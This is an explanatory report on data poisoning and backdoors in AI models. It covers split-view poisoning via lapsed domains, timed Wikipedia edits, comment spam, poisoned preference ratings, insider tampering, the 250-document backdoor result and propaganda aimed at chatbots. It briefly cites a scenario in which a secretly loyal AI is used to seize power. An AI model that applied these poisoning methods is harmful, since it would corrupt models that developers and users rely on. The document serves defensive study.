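# Training-Data Poisoning and Model-Design Weaknesses as Attack Routes into AI Systems

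## How an AI model is built and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is software that gets its behaviour mostly from examples. A programmer writes a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the model's answers fit the examples. The weights then determine what the model does with new inputs. Anyone who can tamper with the examples, the weights or the procedure can change the model's behaviour without touching the finished product. In *data poisoning*, the best-known method, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This is often a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, which can be a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance.

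*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters to 2008. The report is the current edition of AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is meant to give the field a common vocabulary.

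A bank that wants to screen payments might start with a language model, which has learned to continue text, and train it to read each payment (the amount, the payee, the reference line the sender typed, the account's recent history) and answer "fraud" or "legitimate". Many real fraud classifiers are simpler, but building this one involves every stage where an attacker might get in.

### From raw data to a working model

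The text for the language model comes mainly from the public web because no other source is big enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text to make the best use of the computing power. Nobody reads all of that text, so anyone who can publish or edit a web page has some chance of contributing to it. The bank's own collection contains only its past payments, but an outsider can add to it by behaving like a customer. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a comparable case in which a seller opens fake accounts and posts good reviews so that a shop's model learns to recommend the seller's products.

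Cleaning scripts then remove duplicates and junk from the raw data and put the rest into one format. For the fraud task, somebody also has to label each past payment, and this may be a contractor or an outside service. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a lifecycle assessment that Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a separate entry for unreliable labelling sources. The scripts are as exposed as the labels. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that a compromised library could truncate text or skew numbers during this step. If a script quietly cut off the reference line, the bank's model would miss part of the evidence even though every stored record was intact.

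The next step is *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, in which the model practises predicting the next token across the whole web collection. Few banks do this themselves. They take a pretrained model from a supplier, along with the effects of any tampering that happened there. An attacker inside the training environment can edit the weights or the training code. Vassilev and colleagues describe one attack that lowers the model's accuracy on chosen categories by interfering only with the random numbers used in training. The attacker can also plant an *architectural backdoor* by altering the *computational graph*, the fixed sequence of operations that the model applies to its input. This kind of backdoor is in neither the data nor the weights.

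In *post-training*, the bank turns the general model into its fraud screener by training it further on labelled payments. Developers of chat assistants usually add another round, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These datasets are much smaller than the web collection, and many people may contribute to them. Researchers have poisoned preference data so that a planted phrase switches off a model's refusals. Post-training can also produce an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes an existing model's behaviour. Developers share adapters much as they share models.

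To package the model, the team saves the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), converts them to the format that the production machines need, and often compresses the weights, for instance from 32 bits each to 8. Smith and Ingram cite several attacks that are triggered by compression, so a bank that tested only the uncompressed version would have tested the model before the attack took effect. Attackers can also get in through build tools. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public package index, under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, and the installer gave the public copy priority. The package stole usernames and files. Smith and Ingram do not report that it altered any models, but code running in that position could as easily rewrite training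 data.

Finally, the model goes into service, but many systems continue training. If the bank retrains every month on newly judged payments, its live traffic becomes training data. The real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all exploited such updates. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day in 2016. Spammers sent Gmail's filter millions of emails to change what it classified as spam. Someone fed near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, until it misclassified that ransomware family. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process, but they also report that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Both statements can be true only if "control" includes something as limited as owning a few web addresses.

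| Stage | What the attacker changes | Access it takes | Damage to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages, public datasets, the stream of customer payments | A web page or a lapsed web address; an ordinary customer account | The model learns a false association, and so does any other model that uses the same data |
| Cleaning and labelling | Labels; filtering and formatting scripts | A labelling contractor's account; a software library that the scripts import | One type of fraud enters training as "legitimate", or useful evidence disappears |
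| Pretraining | Training code, weights, computational graph | A position inside the supplier or its computing provider | Every customer of the base model inherits the flaw |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning examples, preference ratings, adapters | A rater's or employee's account; a popular shared adapter | A backdoor aimed at the fraud task itself |
| Packaging | Model files, conversion and compression steps, software dependencies | An account on a model repository; a build tool | The bank runs a different model from the one it tested, or runs hostile code when it loads the file |
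| Deployment | Stored weights and configuration | An administrator's account; a misconfigured cloud service | Someone swaps or edits the model after approval |
| Retraining | New examples from live use | Ordinary use of the service, in volume | A fraud pattern gradually becomes normal |

Much of the access column consists of ordinary intrusion or account misuse. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have such access will often find using it more practical than the mathematically elaborate attacks in academic papers. That seems right for the middle rows but is less clear for collection and retraining, where the attacker needs no intrusion.

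Official documents classify attacks and weaknesses in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system (predictive, like the fraud screener, or generative), the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists weaknesses by phase (design, development, deployment and maintenance) and marks each as belonging to AI, to ordinary software or to both. It marks 15 of its 32 entries as both but, oddly, marks insider threats as AI alone.

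### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. An attacker who gets enough wrong labels into the bank's data makes the screener block rent payments and let thefts through, until the bank switches it off. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it denies people a working service, and note that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects it.

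Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for a few chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might want the model to let payments to one shell company pass but otherwise work as before. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger later, because the model has learned the wrong thing about that payee. This attack is hardest to defend against when the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, because a reviewer who checks each label finds nothing wrong.

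A backdoor is more flexible. The bank's model might pass any payment, to anyone, whose amount matches a value the attacker chose in advance. OWASP gives a similar example. The attacker has to reach the system twice, once during training to plant the association and again during use to present the trigger. The second step is trivial for a fraudster who is also a customer. BadNets, the first published backdoor attack of this kind, dates from 2017 and worked on images. Its model classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a small yellow square on it. OWASP uses "targeted" to mean a backdoor, while the NIST taxonomy treats targeted and backdoor poisoning as separate categories.

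### Measuring an attack

Suppose the bank keeps 10,000 past payments aside for testing, 200 of them fraudulent. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test cases, without any trigger, that the model gets right. An untampered model misses 40 of the frauds and wrongly stops 60 genuine payments, so it is right 9,900 times, or 99.00%. A backdoored one misses the same 40 and wrongly stops 62, which gives 98.98%. Nobody would investigate that. (A model that called every payment legitimate would score 98%, so accuracy is a poor guide here even without an attacker.)

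*Attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended. If the tester adds the trigger to the 200 frauds and the backdoored model labels 180 of them "legitimate", the rate is 90%. But 40 of those 180 would have passed without the trigger. If the tester counts only the 160 frauds that the model normally catches, 140 now pass, and the rate is 87.5%. A careless tester might add the trigger to all 10,000 payments and count every "legitimate" as a success. If all 9,800 genuine payments pass, the total is 9,980 out of 10,000, or 99.8%. The model is the same in all three cases, so a success rate means little unless it is reported with the rule for which tests count. For models that write text, a person or a program must also decide whether the output counts as what the attacker intended.

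Detectors of poisoned data are judged by two measures. *Recall* is the share of poisoned items that a detector catches, and the *false positive rate* is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. If 100 of a million training records are poisoned, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 poisoned records along with 9,999 clean ones. The same measures apply to detectors that classify whole models as clean or compromised.

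### Why there is nothing to patch

An ordinary security bug is usually a fault in the code, which a programmer can fix and then check with a test that failed before the change and passes after it. OWASP observes that reviewers of a backdoored model have no code to inspect and can't interpret the weights by eye, and that testers mostly use normal cases, which don't activate the backdoor. Passing the bank's accuracy test therefore gives very little *assurance*, meaning evidence, preferably from an independent checker, that a stated security claim holds.

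Detecting backdoors would be difficult even with better tools. Vassilev and colleagues describe a result by Khaddaj and co-authors showing that, without some further assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The bank's model may have learned from honest records that payments with "rent" in the reference line are nearly always legitimate. A planted link between some other word and "legitimate" has the same form, and the weights don't record where either link came from. Khaddaj and co-authors have a detection method that works if the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but this gives an attacker a reason to make it weaker. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no equivalent of the security proofs that cryptographers can often give, so the evidence for most defences is that they have worked in tests so far.

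Many of the weaknesses in the table are ordinary bugs that a security team should patch as usual, but a patch does not undo changes an attacker has already made to the model. Undoing them may require finding the bad records, removing them and training again. The bank can redo its own post-training, at some expense, but only the supplier can redo the pretraining. Repair also requires *provenance*, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. A bank that cannot tell which records came from the compromised contractor may well retrain on the same poisoned data. Further training on clean data or pruning parts of the network takes less work, but some backdoors have survived further training. Poisoned records can be effective even when they are rare. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and British partners, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

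### Poisoning and prompt injection

*Prompt injection*, which people often confuse with poisoning, occurs when text in the material a model reads at run time acts as an instruction. Suppose a fraudster types a sentence into the reference line telling the screener to approve the payment, and the screener complies. The model's weights haven't changed, so it will treat the next payment without such a sentence as usual. The weakness exists because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind decades of SQL injection, where a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command.

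Poisoning happens before or during training, and its effect stays in the model until someone removes it. An injection attack might look the same to the bank's fraud team at first, since both could appear as odd text in a reference line and a theft that went through. The bank can respond to injection by filtering the field or limiting what the model may decide alone, and keep the model. But if the cause is a backdoor, the model itself is suspect, along with every other system that uses it.

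Many assistants fetch documents from a company store and add them to the prompt. OWASP counts tampering with those documents as data poisoning, reasoning that they influence the model just as training data does. Its advice to protect the store as carefully as the training set is sound. But the tampering changes no weights, and if the assistant keeps no other copy, deleting the altered document ends the effect, so for repair purposes it belongs with the run-time attacks.

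Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running in OWASP's list of top risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Data and model poisoning and supply-chain risks each have a separate entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). The order reflects what practitioners worry about. A low count of incidents offers little reassurance about poisoning in particular, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no incident to record.

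## How poisoned data gets into a training set

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker had already placed bad examples in the training data, and measured the harm they caused. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider with little money could place them there. Both exploit the delay between when somebody checks web content and when somebody copies it for training.

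### Buying the addresses that a dataset points to

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because storing the images is expensive and raises copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published. LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 400 million pairs of addresses and captions.

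If the holder of a web domain stops paying the registration fee, anyone can register the name and serve a different picture at the old address. The download tool then pairs that picture with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose pictures have captions that already mention a useful subject.

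The researchers looked up which domains had lapsed in ten datasets and ranked them by images per dollar. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and the same share of another large dataset, COYO-700M. For $1,000, the minimum shares in their table range from 0.01% of the largest English dataset to 0.61% of a small 2014 collection of celebrity faces, though their text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

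Poisoning a dataset through lapsed domains works only if people still download the dataset. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled for that dataset and little else. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

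They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000. The model they trained on it gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, the researchers searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. After the researchers alerted the maintainers, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, which lets the download tool reject an image that has changed. This check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online in 2023, but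 only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who requires a match loses most of the data.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on the complete snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, because it doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is rarely still there when the snapshot software reaches the article.

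An attacker can estimate when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy an article and time a malicious edit to be live at that moment, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. When they studied the process, the English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If the software copied an article seven hours into the last snapshot, it will probably copy it about seven hours into the next one. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. An edit that is live when the software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

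An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article before the snapshot software copies it, but late enough that editors don't revert the change first. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining these delays with the errors in their predictions of when each article would be copied, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. They describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but concede that IP address bans and limits on editing would prevent an attack at that scale. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, and an attacker targeting a single article can try again at the next snapshot. Smaller editions are often easier to poison. Estimates for the other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

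For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits and relied only on logs. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia is a small part of a language model's training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies around two billion web pages a month. Developers discard much of such an archive, so text on a crawled page may never reach a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would get through.

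Their attacker runs software that posts comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The chance that one attempt ends up in the training data is a product of three terms:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each term after the first counts only the cases that passed the step before.

For the first term, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced real comments with planted ones of about 37 words, and ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text from a page's code. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases. The last term covers the filters that discard unsuitable pages. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages,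 a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so about 5.5% passed all three.

The product is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013 (0.13%). Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction and don't explain the difference. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor in the Anthropic experiment, has to try 250 ÷ 0.0013 pages, or roughly 190,000. Most of those attempts take almost no effort, because 96.6% of the pages have no comment section and the software moves on. The software would post on a little under 6,500 pages.

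The first term is probably too high, because it counts pages that show comments, including those where a stranger's software can't post one. In a separate, larger sample, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that worked without an account. If that share holds generally, an attacker who doesn't register accounts needs more than 800,000 pages.

The injections were also simulated, by replacing comments in saved copies of web pages. Those comments had already got past whatever spam filter or moderator each site used, and a planted comment might not. The researchers posted real comments only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allow anonymous posting. The filtering rates come from a single developer's pipeline, and commercial laboratories may filter more strictly or crawl different pages.

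Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would probably need between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. That seems fair, given how cheap spam is. Their comparison with Wikipedia is less helpful. They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that figure.

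Advertisements failed as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch them. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose content the text extractor could not read. The little text it did extract came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code.

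### Routes inside an organisation

People who work on a dataset can also poison it, a threat that Carlini and colleagues exclude by assuming that everyone who maintains or downloads a dataset is honest. An insider's poisoned data is more likely to reach training than a poisoned web comment. A contractor's false labels go straight into training, and an employee who can write to the training folder can change records after reviewers have approved them. If several teams use the same data store, a single stolen password may be enough to alter the data for all of them.

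User feedback gives outsiders some influence over training, because chat services ask people to rate answers and some providers train later versions on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that uses only prompts and ratings. The user can't write the model's answers, so they ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approve the answer whenever the false one comes up. In the provider's records, this looks like a preference for the false statement.

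The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 ratings, after poisoning 200 of them. The false claims concerned things that don't exist, such as an invented animal. On questions with two possible answers, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the prompts. Since 51% is about what guessing would give, the simpler attack removed the model's ability to identify the animal as fictitious but did little to make it favor the false answer.

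Mixing poisoned ratings with clean ones gave only limited protection. With false financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the untouched model. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the clean ratings don't cancel the poisoned ones because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions.

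The poisoning was much less effective on open questions. The model usually returned to its old answer about the invented animal, and in a larger run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of answers. The poisoning had more effect on code, where the original 200 poisoned ratings led the model to write programs that skipped a standard check on internet connections in 60% of open-ended tasks. The model could presumably already write both the safe and the unsafe version, and needed little training to favour the unsafe one.

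Most of these results come from one training method. With another common method, the paper reports 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. It is hard to see why Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable. They also couldn't test the safeguards of commercial services.

One of their experiments resembles what a dishonest contractor or employee could do. The researchers wrote the poisoned records directly into the training data, still 200 out of 2,000, and the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open answers. The increase over the user's attack was largest in open answers, which is how people use a chatbot. Write access to the data therefore seems far more useful to an attacker than the ability to rate answers, at least for planting new facts in a small model.

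An insider could do more than plant a false fact in a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who poisons data to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, then uses the system to seize power. Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note about a possible threat, and nobody has reported a case.

### What people have tried

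Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text meant to damage the companies' models. Its members are anonymous, but a source claimed that they work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism, a technology news site following up a report in The Register. The project aims to make models worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor, and no one has published a measurement of any effect.

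Since early 2024, artists have been able to poison their pictures with Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago. It makes small changes that viewers barely notice but that cause an image generator trained on the pictures to learn the wrong association, so that a request for a dog might produce something like a cat. Nightshade differs from most poisoning because the artist alters only their own work and the harm falls on whoever trains on it. It worked on models in the researchers' experiments, but whether it has damaged any commercial generator is unknown.

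The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from their training data, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites figures showing that one of the sites had under 1,000 visitors a day.

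The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the intended readers were machines and called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the analysts who coined the term, refers only to a "potential intent".

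The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained leaked documents that include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's story. The plan doesn't show that the agency built all the pages or that they reached a model.

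Pravda articles have reached the raw data used to build training sets. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 37 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of even a single month's crawl, though they could matter more on subjects that few other sites cover.

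DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them. Its method was to give a model the opening of an article and see whether it continued word for word. This needs a large model without chat training, and the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, learned from data that ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results:

- The model reproduced almost verbatim a 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
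- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites whose pages load their text by script. Common Crawl had saved empty shells, for the same reason that it misses advertisements.

A model can be trained on a page without memorising it, so the Doppelgänger result doesn't prove that Meta filtered the site out. Reciting the RT article also doesn't show that the model would assert the article's claims when asked about Ukraine. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" fairly describes the archive, but these tests don't support it as a claim about any model's behaviour.

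### Live search is a different channel

Most of the alarming figures about the Pravda network come from chatbots that search the web while they answer. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for a company to train and release a model. They would presumably stop repeating the ranking if the page disappeared from the search results.

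The audits disagree widely, mainly because the researchers asked different kinds of question.

| Audit | What the researchers asked | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Questions about 15 false stories from the Pravda network, put to ten chatbots | About 33% |
| Academic audit, April 2025 | 13 prompts, some broad and some very specific, put to four chatbots | 5% of 416 |
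| Demos, July 2026 | Questions about the claims of one sanctioned Russian outlet, put to five models | About one in six of 3,000 |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Questions on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, put to two models | About 70% of 128 for each model |

The academic audit is the peer-reviewed article *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for mixing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the article's own test, 8% of answers cited a Pravda site, almost always in response to very narrow questions. It attributes these citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up whatever exists.

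The October 2026 results fit that explanation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose such subjects, and both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten. That rate measures how chatbots behave where reliable coverage is missing, not how often an ordinary user meets propaganda. The think tank Demos, as reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), also attributes part of the problem to search. It calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents before answering.

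None of these audits isolates what a model learned in training. To do that, a researcher would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the suspect pages, which only the developers can do at full scale.

### Has anyone backdoored a production model this way?

There is no well-documented public case of a production language model being backdoored through web data, feedback or a labelling contractor. The attacks on Tay, Gmail's filter and VirusTotal corrupted deployed systems, but they changed general behaviour and planted no hidden trigger.

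The closest claim about a named language model comes from Lakera, which sells AI security products. Its blog describes hidden prompts in code comments on the code-sharing site GitHub, which allegedly planted a backdoor in a DeepSeek model when somebody trained it further on that code. Lakera's account has not been independently confirmed. Even if it is accurate, the backdoor was in the further-trained version, and the model DeepSeek offered to the public may not have been affected.

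## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether later training removes it

A few hundred poisoned documents achieve little if an attack needs a few million. Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually set the amount as a share of that data, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked hard to attack, because 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount needed grows with the dataset.

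### Two hundred and fifty documents

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the number of tokens per weight, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each of these 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made in training).

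The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because it shows up straight after pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers wouldn't show up at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, which corresponded to noticeably broken text. Because this test uses an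 average across passages, its result is not an attack success rate.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 500, models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at nearly the same point in training. The threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues did not test any number in between.

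The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train a model with 600 million weights. The second share is about 22 times as large, but the small models were not much easier to poison, so the share of poisoned data did not determine success.

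### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

The team also tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This time they measured an attack success rate, the percentage of triggered outputs that changed language. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share.

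The model needed more poisoned examples when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into the same batch. A batch is the set of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, which is called a gradient step. When they filled whole batches with poisoned examples, the backdoor took about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 examples. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than 50 spread over many. How the examples are arranged probably matters little for an attack through the web, where the poisoned pages would be scattered anyway.

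The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's open chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch into German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. An organisation that fine-tunes a model therefore can't expect extra clean data to offset a contractor's poisoned records.

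The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for b gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs about five more examples for a hundred times more data. The actual runs needed more than the formula predicts, perhaps because the printed constants are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit as well. The formula is useful for showing how slowly b grows, which is with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Their formula for the pretraining runs doesn't contain n.

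Other training settings changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. The learning rate controls how far each gradient step changes the weights. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. With Llama, poisoned examples placed at the very end of fine-tuning worked only if there were about 100 or more, and they failed if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then, as it does in many training schedules. The number needed is "near-constant" as the dataset grows, for one behaviour and one training recipe.

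### Is it the number or the share?

Davies and Gal (2025), two members of the team, made a stronger claim in a short public announcement, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They wrote that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments cover models with up to 13 billion weights and datasets of up to 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 11 trillion tokens estimated for a model with 520 billion weights. Nobody has shown publicly that the number of documents needed stays the same between those sizes, though the results show no sign that it starts to rise.

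A good theory would make the extrapolation safer. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically analyze a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, relabels them as the other class, and shifts each by a distance α in a fixed direction. This shift is the trigger. They ask how strong the trigger must be, for a given share, before the trained neuron misclassifies most points that carry it.

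Suppose first that the neuron can only draw a straight boundary. The poison tilts the boundary in proportion to πα. A triggered point lies a distance α along the same direction, so the tilt pushes it towards the wrong class in proportion to πα × α = πα². To keep that push constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to 1/√π, so with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong.

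The attack is easier when the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, in this case the square of the input's component along some direction. The poison adds a squared term that responds to the trigger, with a strength proportional to πα², where π is the poisoned share of the training data and α is the strength of the trigger. On a triggered point this term contributes πα² × α² = πα⁴, so α needs to grow only in proportion to 1/π^(1/4) to keep the same effect as π shrinks. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to π², which is negligible for small shares.

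Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the constant-number finding, which seems too generous. Their result explains why networks that learn features are easier to poison than simple linear models. But under their result, the attack still gets harder as the poisoned share falls, whereas the language models in the 2025 experiments responded to the same trigger at very different shares. The derivation also assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples isn't a variable in it. Their tests poisoned at least 1% of a class, thousands of times the share in the largest language models. It also isn't clear what would count as the "strength" of a trigger made of words.

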